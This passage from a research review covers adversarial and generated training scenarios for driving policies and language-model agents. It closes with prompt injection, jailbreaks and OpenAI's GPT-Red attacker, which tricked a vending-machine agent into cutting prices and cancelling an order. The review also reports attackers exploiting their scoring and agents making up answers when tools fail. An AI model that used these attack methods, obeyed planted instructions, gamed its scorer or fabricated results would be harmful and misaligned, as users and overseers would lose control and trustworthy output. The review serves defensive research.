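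The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20. The reported percentages imply a total of about 15,360, or 32 paths for each of the study's 480 scenes, so the count seems to include scenes on which the researchers had tuned the network. The average minimum time to collision in the remaining attacks was about the same as before, at 0.58 seconds.

"Avoidable" here means avoidable by this particular expert, which causes errors in both directions. The expert has access to future events, so it can brake for a car before that car shows any sign of turning, while a learner may be unable to avoid the crash. But the expert can only brake, accelerate and follow its lane. If swerving is the only way to avoid a crash, the expert crashes, the scene counts as unsolvable, and the network learns to stop producing such scenes, so a policy trained this way may get little practice at swerving.

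### Why the weight 1 − p depends on solvable scenes

AlignADV samples training scenes with a weight of 1 − p, where p is the policy's predicted chance of success, so the policy gets the most practice on the scenes it is most likely to fail. An unsolvable scene has p = 0 and keeps the highest possible weight because practice cannot raise p. The weights of the other scenes shrink as the policy improves.

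The next table shows the share of training that would go to unsolvable scenes if the predictions were perfect. The two columns use the shares of unsolvable scenes before and after AlignADV's tuning:

| Policy's success on solvable scenes | 4% of scenes unsolvable | 0.13% of scenes unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 29% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 81% | 12% |

Without the tuning, a very good policy would spend most of its training on hopeless scenes. The tuning makes the rule workable for policies as good as those in this study, but the problem would return as policies approached the reliability of a real car.

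Weighting scenes by learnability, p(1 − p), would avoid this problem, but it would also give no weight to solvable scenes that the policy has never survived. The weight 1 − p ranks those scenes highest, which is an advantage for rare dangers, provided that the policy sometimes succeeds by chance and has something to learn from.

Running the policy on every scene to measure p would be slow, so Mei and colleagues trained a network to predict it. One of the network's inputs is a "behavioural fingerprint", which records how the policy would steer and accelerate in 149 fixed situations. The others describe how the policy would act in the scene itself and give estimates, from the policy and two expert policies, of how well those actions would turn out. The network was right in 73% of cases. In the 10% of cases where it predicted failure most strongly, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. Removing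 the fingerprint lowered these figures only slightly, to 72.8% and 87.4%.

### What AlignADV gained

The researchers trained on 382 scenes and tested on the other 98. "Completion" in this table is the average share of the route that the car covered:

| Training scenes | How scenes were chosen | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Completion, ordinary traffic | Crashes, attacks | Completion, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
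| Recorded traffic | At random | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT | At random | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Avoidable attacks | At random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Avoidable attacks | By fixed difficulty | 14.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% | 66.2% |
| Avoidable attacks | By past results | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 69.2% |
| Avoidable attacks | By 1 − p (full AlignADV) | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

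Removing the unsolvable scenes reduced crashes and raised completion, so the policy did not become safer by driving timidly. Choosing scenes by 1 − p reduced crashes further in ordinary traffic. Under attack, it lowered the crash rate from 33.3% to 31.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The whole improvement over CAT in ordinary traffic is about four fewer crashes per run through the 98 test scenes.

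AlignADV also reached a crash rate below 16% in ordinary traffic after about 564,000 training steps, 40.6% fewer than the 950,000 CAT needed. It reached the corresponding target under attack in 30.9% fewer steps. CAT's final crash rate was 15.95%, so the 16% target was almost exactly the best level CAT reached, and an easier target might have shown a different saving. The step counts also exclude running the expert and training the predictor beforehand.

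### Attacking everything the driver is paid for

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduced ADV-0, which uses the same preference technique as AlignADV for nearly the opposite purpose. AlignADV tunes its generator once, before training, towards paths that an expert can survive, whereas ADV-0 keeps tuning its generator during training, towards whichever paths most reduce the current learner's performance.

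The attacker's goal is to lower the learner's total return, which covers progress and comfort as well as collisions. It can therefore earn reward by making the car stall at a junction or leave the road. The ideal attacker chooses a path Y with probability

P*(Y) ∝ P₀(Y) × exp(−J(Y)/τ)

where P₀(Y) is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, J(Y) is the learner's return when the other car takes that path, and τ sets how aggressive the attacker is. If one path lowers the return by 0.2 more than another, a τ of 0.1 makes it about 7.4 times as likely, relative to ordinary traffic. With a τ of 5, the factor is only 1.04, so the attacks are close to ordinary variation. In the experiments, a τ of 0.1 worked best. Values near zero, which almost always select the worst path, seemed to overwhelm the learner early in training.

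The method comes with a theorem linking performance under attack to performance in the real world:

J_real ≥ J_adv − (√2 × γ × V_max/(1 − γ)) × √D

J_real and J_adv are the policy's expected returns in real traffic and under attack. V_max is the largest possible return, γ is the discount that makes later rewards count slightly less, and D measures how far the attacker's behavior departs from the original traffic model. A policy that does well against an attacker that stays close to ordinary traffic should therefore do well in real traffic.

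The theorem provides a very weak guarantee. With a discount of 0.99, a common choice, the number in front of √D is about 140 times the largest possible return. Even a small shift in the traffic, with D = 0.01, would allow the real return to be lower by 14 times that maximum, so the theorem does not exclude any outcome. It also assumes that real rare events stay close to the traffic model. A model that has learned from recordings of cars is not useful for predicting a child running out from behind a van. The theorem gives a reason to keep attackers realistic, but the evidence that ADV-0 works has to come from experiments.

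Those experiments are unusually thorough. The team trained policies with six learning algorithms, five times each, and tested them against several kinds of attack. These are the average crash rates:

| Trained with | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's attacks | CAT's attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 31.0% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 27.9% |
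| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 21.7% |

ADV-0's policies handled CAT's attacks better than CAT's own policies did, and they handled the rule-based attacks better than policies trained on those attacks, so they had learned more than how to beat one attacker.

The researchers also tested the policies on rare situations found in real recordings, such as near-collisions, hard braking and unusual paths. With other traffic able to react, the average minimum time to collision was 0.99 seconds for ADV-0's policies, 0.83 for CAT's and 0.59 for those trained on recorded traffic. The near-miss rates were 63%, 83% and 90%, respectively. Because collisions don't count as near misses, a policy could lower its rate by crashing more often, but the longer times to collision suggest that this did not happen. These results are better evidence than a test on generated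 attacks because no attacker designed the events. However, the scenes came from the dataset that supplied the training traffic, and near misses were still the usual outcome.

### A language model as the attacker

The attacks described so far come from networks trained on recorded traffic, which limits how unusual the attacks can be. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that processes both images and text. The program picks the vehicle nearest the learner and drafts an ordinary path for it. Gemini then edits the path to make it dangerous, and a final stage smooths the result so that a real car could drive it. Training alternates between edited and ordinary episodes.

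The researchers had the model edit existing paths because those it generated from scratch were not challenging enough. They also limited it to six manoeuvres, including sudden braking, cutting in and making a U-turn, which a fixed table assigns according to where the vehicle is. The model can vary how a car cuts in, but it cannot add other manoeuvres.

The VILTA paper trained driving policies in one simulated town and tested them there and in two others. In drives with a dangerous vehicle, the average crash rate was 34% for VILTA, 48% for an earlier method called VLM-RL, and 57% for CAT. In ordinary traffic, the rates were 21%, 25% and 29%. With a dangerous vehicle, VILTA also had the lowest crash rate in both unfamiliar towns. But judging by the numbers, each training run was tested on only about ten drives, with three runs per method, so a few crashes could change the results. The dangerous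 vehicles also followed VILTA's own selection rules.

### How CAT performed in other hands

Because CAT is the standard method to beat, several teams have now rerun it. This allows a rough check on the original result. All the following crash rates come from recorded Waymo scenes in the same simulator, MetaDrive:

| Source | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Reduction, percentage points |
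|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 19.9% | 13.4% | 6.5 |
| Mei and colleagues | 18.7% | 16.0% | 2.7 |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | 20.9% | 18.3% | 2.6 |
| Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School* | 18.2% | 16.2% | 2.0 |

The later studies found less than half the original benefit. They used different scenes and training lengths, and each promoted a rival method, so the researchers had little reason to get the best results from CAT. The studies are also not independent, since Jian Sun of Tongji University worked on all three. Still, a benefit of two or three percentage points is probably a fairer expectation than six.

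Ye and colleagues also questioned whether training should keep getting more dangerous. They compared different mixtures of scenes over 12 rounds and kept those that produced the best-driving policies. The winning mixtures moved from dense traffic to smooth driving, then to fast interactions and awkward road layouts, and finally to slow, well-spaced traffic, so difficulty did not rise steadily.

With equal training, a fixed schedule based on this pattern scored 82.7 out of 100 on a combined measure, compared with 80.1 for CAT and 78.6 for recorded traffic. Finding the schedule took ten times as many training steps as using it once. On a second dataset, nuScenes, the schedule reduced collisions only from 22.2% to 21.9%. Its advantage there came mainly from leaving the road less often.

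### Rendering danger for cameras

Most of these policies receive a simplified description of the traffic, such as vehicle positions or an overhead map. To train a system that drives from camera images, someone must also produce images of the dangerous car. One option is a learned world model, a network trained on driving recordings to generate what the cameras would show next. Such models can produce very varied scenes, but Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) point out in *CriticalScenes* that the exact position and timing of each vehicle are hard to control. The models can also invent details. These are serious faults in training data for emergencies, where half a metre can decide whether a crash is avoidable.

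The alternative is to rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions, add or move a vehicle, and render the scene again from the car's cameras. The usual technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as many soft, coloured blobs. Rebuilding a street this way gives control over the geometry, but only for places and conditions that somebody has recorded. A world model could in principle show the same street flooded, though there would be no recording to check it against.

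*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) made the second approach much faster. Its network rebuilds a street in 22 seconds, while methods that optimise each scene separately need about 20 minutes. The program then inserts a vehicle and searches for a path that would hit the recorded car but leave it at least one way to escape. The program could find no escape in 15% of the conflicts when the search ignored the surrounding traffic, and in 1% when it took the traffic into account. Each usable scene took 112 seconds to produce, compared with more than 1,200 for two methods that generate video.

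The researchers retrained three existing driving systems on data in which these generated dangerous scenes made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the mixture. They first ran an open-loop test, in which the system plans a path but doesn't drive it, so its mistakes don't affect the rest of the scene. On dangerous scenes, all three systems did best with the 100% mixture. Their collision rates, which started at around 20%, fell by 9% to 12% in relative terms, or only about two percentage points.

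The result changed when the systems drove in a closed-loop simulator, where all three did best when generated dangerous scenes made up 25% or 50% of the training data. UniAD, for example, scored 0.331 with none and 0.413 with 25%. The test had only ten scenes, too few to identify the best share, but its results support mixing in ordinary driving, as Dagdanov and colleagues did.

### The same scenes, two different results

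Theocharous and colleagues found that the benefit can also depend heavily on the system. They rebuilt 53 recorded streets and redirected a vehicle in each towards the recording car. For every threat, they computed a path that avoided it by braking or steering. They then retrained two systems, UniAD and SparseDrive, to imitate these escapes, using 100 generated scenes and 100 ordinary ones. Finally, they ran each version 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop crash test with different rendering software:

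| System | All collisions | Frontal | Stationary obstacle | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 66.7% | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% |
| UniAD, retrained | 65.2% | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% |
| SparseDrive, original | 52.7% | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% |
| SparseDrive, extra paths but no retraining | 57.0% | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% |
| SparseDrive, extra paths and retraining | 28.2% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% |

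SparseDrive's collision rate fell by nearly half, while UniAD's barely changed. Open-loop results would have suggested the reverse. On 20 new dangerous scenes, the distance between UniAD's planned position three seconds ahead and the computed escape fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres, while SparseDrive's rose slightly, from 2.0 to 2.4 metres. A car can plan a path close to the computed escape and still crash when it has to replan continually. It can also escape safely by a different path.

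The researchers hypothesize that SparseDrive benefited because it plans by choosing from a set of stored paths, to which they had added nine evasive ones. The extra paths were harmful without retraining, so they alone cannot explain the improvement. Nobody tested retraining without the extra paths.

SparseDrive's improvement came with worse results on ordinary recordings. Its error three seconds ahead rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its planned collisions rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. Its closed-loop results peaked after the second of five rounds of retraining. The researchers reported the version from that round, so the 28.2% may slightly overstate its performance if they used the same crash test to choose it.

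All the scene-building methods here use vehicles as the main threat. The CAT paper lists pedestrians and cyclists as future work. Theocharous and colleagues check that existing driving systems can detect the threatening vehicle in the finished images, which keeps out badly rendered cars but could also discourage scenes with hidden ones. So far, these generators have mostly taught cars to react to visible dangers. Camera images would be a good way to teach caution around parked vans, because a van in an image blocks the view of what is behind it.

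### What a road record could add

All of these results come from simulators. A fleet's record on real streets can show whether its cars crash less often than human drivers, and for common crashes it can do so fairly quickly. At the human crash rate that Liu and Feng give, a fleet would have about 19 crashes in ten million miles. Deaths are much harder to assess, because a fleet with the human fatality rate they give would still have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without a fatal crash.

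Crediting a good record to simulated training is even harder, because a company that trains on generated crashes also changes its sensors, maps, software and service area over the same period. The Santa Monica collision, for example, doesn't show whether training with simulated children helped the Waymo car brake, or whether different training would have taught it to pass the school more slowly.

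The missing experiment would compare two versions of the same driving system that differ only in whether they trained on generated dangerous scenarios. Researchers could make that comparison without putting anyone at risk by using Feng and colleagues' test-track method, in which a real car responds to simulated traffic.

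## Generated tasks for language-model agents

A driving simulator already has roads, physics and a clear definition of a crash. To train a language model as an agent, somebody usually has to build the equivalent for each new kind of work. Such an agent acts by calling tools, such as a booking database or a web browser, and uses the results to choose its next step. For example, an airline's customer-service agent may have to decide whether a customer can cancel a flight, which depends on the cabin class, the time since booking and the customer's insurance. Most requests are simple, but in a rare case a customer might change a booking in a way that affects the refund and then cancel it.

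Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, list three things that a training environment for agents must contain:

- a task, such as a request to cancel a flight;
- a world whose state can change, such as a database in which a cancelled booking stays cancelled;
- a checker, which decides whether the agent succeeded.

An error in any of the three can ruin a level. For example, if the checker requires a refund that the airline's rules forbid, training rewards the agent for breaking those rules.

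### Letting difficulty follow ability

Most of the methods in this section train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts the same task several times, and Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the score of attempt i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group's average reward) / (group's standard deviation)

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing. As with learnability, the useful tasks are those the model solves only some of the time, so difficulty has to rise as the model improves, but not too fast.

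The simplest rule raises the difficulty limit when the model does well. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 handwritten problem generators for reasoning tasks that need no tools, such as sorting, Sudoku and integration. Each generator has numbered difficulty levels, and a program checks the answers. Training starts at level 0 and draws problems evenly from the current range of levels. Once the model has made enough attempts at the top level and got at least 90% right, the limit rises by one. When the range becomes too wide, the easiest level is dropped.

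Zeng and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving on its original training data. Its average score on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training raised the score by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power. The two runs differed in both their problems and their difficulty rule, but another experiment tested the rule alone. In that experiment, they trained on 256 of the generators and tested on 50 others. Training on a fixed range of levels from 0 to 20 gave consistently worse results than using the moving limit, although that limit never went above level 12.

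Training on more generators also steadily improved results on the 50 unseen ones. This does not always hold for agents that work from images. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one model on a mixture of environments gave results 10.7% worse than training a separate model on each. With text versions of the same environments, the loss was only 1.3%.

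A 90% threshold can hide a rare failure, as can the widening ranges for OpenAI's robot hand. The limit would rise even if an agent mishandled every cancellation that followed a booking change, as long as such requests were rare enough.

The second approach trains the task generator. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, reward a language model for writing batches of tasks that the agent solves about half the time:

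R = exp(−β × (p̂ − 0.5)²)

Here p̂ is the agent's success rate on the batch, and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p̂ moves away from the target. The generator learns only from batches with a success rate between 40% and 60%. The agent's success rate on generated tasks started at 14% and settled within that range.

The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it went from 14.2 to 54.5. However, Guo and colleagues split the ALFWorld tasks into single steps for this test, so the score does not measure whether the agent could finish a whole task. GenEnv also did 12.3% better than a version whose generator wrote new tasks but was not trained, which suggests that aiming at the target band is useful in itself.

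In the third approach, a model sets problems for itself. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to both propose and solve short programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. Running the program in Python supplies the correct answer. A puzzle the solver always or never solves earns the proposer nothing. Otherwise, the proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved half the time earns 0.5. Training two 7-billion-parameter models only on these puzzles raised their average mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

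Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained a separate "challenger" to write questions for a solver. One model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. Nothing outside the two models checks the answers, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the challenger's reward as

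R = 1 − 2 × |m − 0.5|

where m is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. This is a serious weakness for rare failures. If the solver makes the same mistake every time, m is 1 and the reward is zero, exactly as for a question that is too easy. If 60% of attempts share a wrong answer, the reward is 0.8 and the wrong answer becomes the training target.

### Writing new worlds and altering old ones

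All of these generators vary the task within a fixed kind of problem. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* goes further by having a language model write the code for each level. The learner here is an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy, which plays a survival game called Craftax. The player has to gather resources and make equipment before it can survive on the deeper floors. Each round of generation works as follows:

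1. Pick a stored level that the policy solves at least half the time, but whose existing variants it solves less than a quarter of the time.
2. Give the language model a description of that level and the policy's recent success rates. The model describes a new level and then writes it in Python.
3. Run the code briefly and discard it if it fails.
4. Train on a mixture of new levels, stored levels and the real game, which always gets 20% of the training.

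The code can change the map, the player's starting equipment and the rules of combat. An early level might place the player next to a workbench with most of the materials for iron armour, and a later one takes this help away.

On 1,024 unseen worlds of the real game, the policy's average return was 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. The gap was larger in rare situations. The best alternative reached the gnome warriors' floor in only 9% of games, so it had little chance to practise fighting them and almost never defeated one. The policy trained on generated levels defeated one in 15% of games. When the program chose the starting level at random in step 1, success against gnome warriors fell to 0.6%, but the average return fell only to 46.44, so the average barely reflected the loss.

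The generator also needs feedback from the learner. When it wasn't given the starting level or the policy's success rates, the average return was 41.12, no better than with ordinary training. *SPADE* applies a similar idea to language models, in which one model both writes environments as code and learns in them. In a test on games, it beat training on fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points.

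Code that a model writes can contain a faulty checker. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, avoid this by leaving an existing environment and its checker alone and adding a layer around them. In a household task where the agent must put a clean mug on a desk, the layer can make three kinds of change:

- A "Stage" changes the starting point, for example by hiding the mug in a closed drawer.
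- A "Contract" changes what the agent can do or observe, for example by cutting the description of the room to two sentences.
- A "Chain" adds a second task, such as heating a potato afterwards.

A language model analyzes the agent's attempts for a weakness, writes a Stage or Contract aimed at it, and tests the result on new attempts. The main experiments left the agent's parameters unchanged and used a program to turn its attempts into written advice for later tasks. On unfamiliar types of ALFWorld task, the agent succeeded 70.4% of the time with advice from altered environments, 61.4% with advice from the original ones, and 61.9% with advice from GenEnv's tasks. GenEnv's large gain therefore did not carry over to this different way of learning.

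The advantage on unfamiliar tasks disappeared when Huang and colleagues trained a model's parameters with reinforcement learning. Success on familiar types of task rose from 81.4% to 87.9%, but on unfamiliar types it was 88.8%, compared with 89.6% for training in the original environments. Keeping the original checker also means scoring only the original goal. If the added layer introduces a hazard, an agent can handle it recklessly and still pass by getting the mug to the desk.

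### How checkers remove the hardest tasks

Many task generators produce a task, ask a model to solve it, and keep it only if the solution passes the checker. This removes broken tasks, but it also removes difficult ones. Suppose half the generated tasks involve two of the airline's rules and half involve ten, and the model has a 90% chance of applying each rule correctly. It solves 81% of the short tasks and 35% of the long ones, so the long tasks make up only 30% of the training set. This imbalance is easy to miss because every task in the set is valid. AlignADV had a similar problem with driving scenes, since it learned to avoid scenes with crashes that its expert driver could not escape.

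Li and colleagues note that there are well-established methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but not for measuring its diversity, complexity and realism. A generator can therefore pass all the usual tests while losing its most useful tasks.

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of checking as "a hidden curriculum selector". Their method, GRADUS, tries to repair failed tasks. It begins with the environment's written rules and code, from which a language model lists every action together with the conditions that lead to each outcome. A cancellation, for instance, may lead to a refund or a refusal. The program combines these outcomes into outlines of longer and longer tasks, and keeps a record of which outcomes it has already covered so that it can favour the neglected ones. Each outline then goes through a loop:

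1. A language model turns the outline into a concrete task with a proposed solution.
2. A simulated customer presents the task to an agent, which makes several attempts and gets feedback between them.
3. The program replays the proposed solution and the agent's actions from the same starting state. If the results agree and the actions follow the rules, it accepts the task.
4. If they disagree, a language model decides whether the task or the agent's attempt was at fault. The program then revises the task or searches for a better attempt.

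Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of the tasks accepted in the first round, 75% of those recovered in the second, and 83% of those recovered in the third. A generator that discarded every initial failure would have lost all the recovered tasks.

Ping and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the generated tasks and solutions. Its success rate rose from 59% to 89% on a customer-service benchmark and from 47% to 83% on a benchmark for in-car voice assistants. Part of the gain comes from using a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to produce the tasks and solutions. When a weaker open model produced them, the scores were 76% and 62%. In a fairer comparison, several methods used Opus 4.5 to train the same smaller model on the same amount of data. GRADUS averaged 76%, while the best of three simpler generators averaged 59%.

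Another experiment separates the effect of repair from the rest of the method. It used the weaker task-writing model and tested on telephone-support tasks:

| Checking and repair | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Several attempts at each task | 68% |
| Several attempts, with feedback between them | 71% |
| The same, with repair of failed tasks | 75% |

Repairing the tasks accounts for about four points here, and the results varied by a few points between runs. The benchmark tasks were new to the trained model, but GRADUS had worked from the same rules and tools. The method still needs one successful attempt before it accepts a task, so it discards any task that the agent in the loop cannot solve.

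AutoGym does not have that restriction. It writes a blueprint that specifies the solution, the information the agent will need and the conditions for success before it builds the world. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The agent has to find 96 delivery records spread over two pages, work out that 78 of the deliveries (81.25%) were on time, and compare that rate with the correct target of 90% rather than an 85% target that the database lists for something else. The program computes the right answer by following the blueprint through the finished database, so a task can be valid even if every agent fails it.

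Keeping every difficult task would also be a mistake. AutoGym generated 350 office tasks at a demanding setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 30% on about 200 of them (57%). After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, of which 109 (39%) were this hard, while the number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143. Many tasks had apparently been hard only because they were broken. The 70 rejected tasks may also have included some that were valid but difficult to verify.

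For the next round, AutoGym makes each type of difficulty easier if the model succeeds less than 30% of the time and harder if it succeeds more than 80%. For example, if agents often read only the first page of records, more tasks will require the second page. The evidence that training on these tasks helps is still limited, because Noronha and colleagues trained only one model, with 8 billion parameters, on a separate set of instruction-following tasks.

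### Rare events or harder ordinary tasks?

Most of these curricula produce harder versions of ordinary tasks, such as a longer list to sort, rather than rare events. GRADUS comes closer to rare events because its record of neglected outcomes leads it to combinations that customers might rarely produce. It covered 1.4 to 2.9 times as many combinations of rules and outcomes as the simpler generators. However, these combinations all come from the written rules and assume that the tools work. Real tools time out, disappear or return wrong data, and an attacker may plant instructions in what they return.

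Some researchers put such faults into training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random and return a message that they were unavailable. A small model tolerated low failure rates, but at 10% it learned more slowly and less steadily because too few attempts succeeded. At that rate, an agent that makes 20 tool calls has only a 12% chance of encountering no faults. The experiment measured how much disruption training could withstand, not whether the faults prepared the model for other kinds of failure.

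*PALADIN* (2025) teaches agents to recover from failures by showing them examples. It inserts failures from seven categories into recordings of agents at work, and GPT-5 writes a suitable recovery for each. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that PALADIN does not control whether the task can still be solved after the failure. If the task can't be solved, the right response may be to stop and report the problem.

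*Bench2Robust* also describes RobustBench-TC, a study whose design is closer to what the question requires. It trained agents on randomly varied disturbances to their observations, actions and rewards, then tested them on failed tool responses, which it had left out of training. But in the test, the first tool call always failed. A fault that appears once, late in a long task, would better imitate a rare event.

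The kind of fault probably matters more than how often it occurs. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents in 1,920 trials with four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed setting, and a wrong value that looked normal. Agents noticed the first three, which produce an error message, more often than the fourth. Models trained to reason at length noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts and recovered no better overall. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents usually admitted failure when a tool refused a request outright, but when a tool returned only part of the data, they made up an answer in as many as 38% of cases.

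An agent trained with "tool unavailable" messages therefore mainly practices handling faults that agents already notice. Quiet faults, such as corrupted data, are hidden like the trolley behind the van. If half of an agent's tool calls return corrupted data during training, it may learn to distrust every result, just as the car learned to stop at every van. Unlike the car, the agent can often check a suspicious value with a second query. A curriculum could reward it for checking when a mistake would have serious consequences and penalize it slightly for each unnecessary check.

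## Attackers trained against language models

Tools sometimes return text written to mislead the agent. Suppose the airline's customer-service agent opens a hotel's web page to check a cancellation policy, and the page contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's card details to a stranger. The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, an attempt to make a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. An injection is indirect if it is in material the agent reads as part of its work, and direct if a user types it into the chat to override the developer's rules.

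In a jailbreak, the user wants harmful help and tries to get around the model's training to refuse such requests. The model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but to handle an indirect injection properly, it has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the page to finish the customer's task.

Researchers score both kinds of attack by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker makes the defending model fail. Some count every attempt separately, while others count a scenario as broken if any of many attempts succeeds. The second method gives much higher rates, so results from the two methods are not comparable.

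### From written tests to trained attackers

Deliberately looking for such failures is called red-teaming, and people originally did it by hand. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits Ethan Perez and colleagues with the idea of training one language model to red-team another. In 2022, Perez's team had a model write test prompts and used reinforcement learning to reward it when a classifier judged the other model's replies toxic.

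In the same year, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tested whether training on discovered failures makes new ones harder to find. Their classifier had to block story continuations in which somebody got hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that it missed, and the researchers retrained it on those examples. This roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, from about 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a tool that helped rewrite the text. The retraining did not reduce performance on ordinary text.

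Human attackers can't write attacks fast enough for a large training run. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the company was using an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to look for weaknesses in its browser agent. The attacker's successor, GPT-Red, followed in July 2026.

### How GPT-Red trains

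*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of self-play in which an attacking model and several defending models learn at the same time. OpenAI built most of the training levels from ordinary tasks that it already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email or writing code. Each round has seven steps:

1. Choose a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
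2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the result of one tool call, and give the attacker a goal, such as stealing a password.
3. Let the attacker try out drafts on the defender, see what happens, and submit a final version.
4. Check that the attack is valid. An invalid one earns nothing.
5. Insert the attack at the chosen place and let the defender carry on with its task.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished the task.
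7. Update both models.

The drafts in step 3 let the attacker see how the defender reacted and change its approach. Wallace and colleagues compared revising drafts with making independent attempts, using a fixed attacker and the same number of queries for each. Revising succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

The validity check keeps the game realistic. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions or how a tool works. Without these limits, the attacker could be rewarded for attacks that no outsider could carry out. The limits also help keep the levels solvable, because the defender can usually succeed by ignoring the planted text.

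Some attackers in the project exploited the scoring. In one task, the developer's rules banned unusual symbols, so the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the scoring program counted that answer as a violation. A defender trained on many such cases might learn to avoid Chinese. GIGAFLOW's driving simulator had a similar problem when tiny gaps in its maps counted as leaving the road.

### Several defenders, and an attacker that keeps learning

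In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because once one worked, it got no extra reward for finding others. Different defenders have different weaknesses, so an attacker that faces many of them gets more reward by probing each one. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, so the attacker had adapted to its targets. Vinitsky and colleagues found that defenders also benefit from varied opponents. Walking robots that had trained against several adversaries coped better with unfamiliar ones.

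The attacker also has to keep learning. A fixed attacker has a limited set of tricks, and once the defender resists them, the defender has few failures left to learn from. In a smaller experiment on direct injections, defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could revise its drafts. During the run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Without anyone writing a curriculum or ranking the attacks by difficulty, they progressed from simple commands to ignore earlier instructions to more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's private reasoning.

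Training only the attacker was not enough either. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained against, and were more likely to repeat one strategy.

The full-scale GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a 2025 public challenge, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of that gap comes from being able to test draft attacks. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without testing it first, and much better when it could query the defender. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also tricked a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office into cutting prices and cancelling another customer's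 order.

### How GPT-5.6 did against the attacks

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for the training of its next model, GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders that had trained alongside GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues tested it in several ways, which differ in how much was new to the model and in who was attacking:

| Test | Attacker | What was new | Result for GPT-5.6 |
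|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of a set of stored attacks | GPT-Red | Harder attacks than in training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Held-out datasets, and all agentic coding tasks | Apparently GPT-Red | The tasks | Within the same range |
| Repeat of the 2025 challenge | GPT-Red, able to query GPT-5.6 | The scenarios and goals | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
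| Recorded attacks from the 2025 challenge | People | The scenarios and the attacker | None succeeded |
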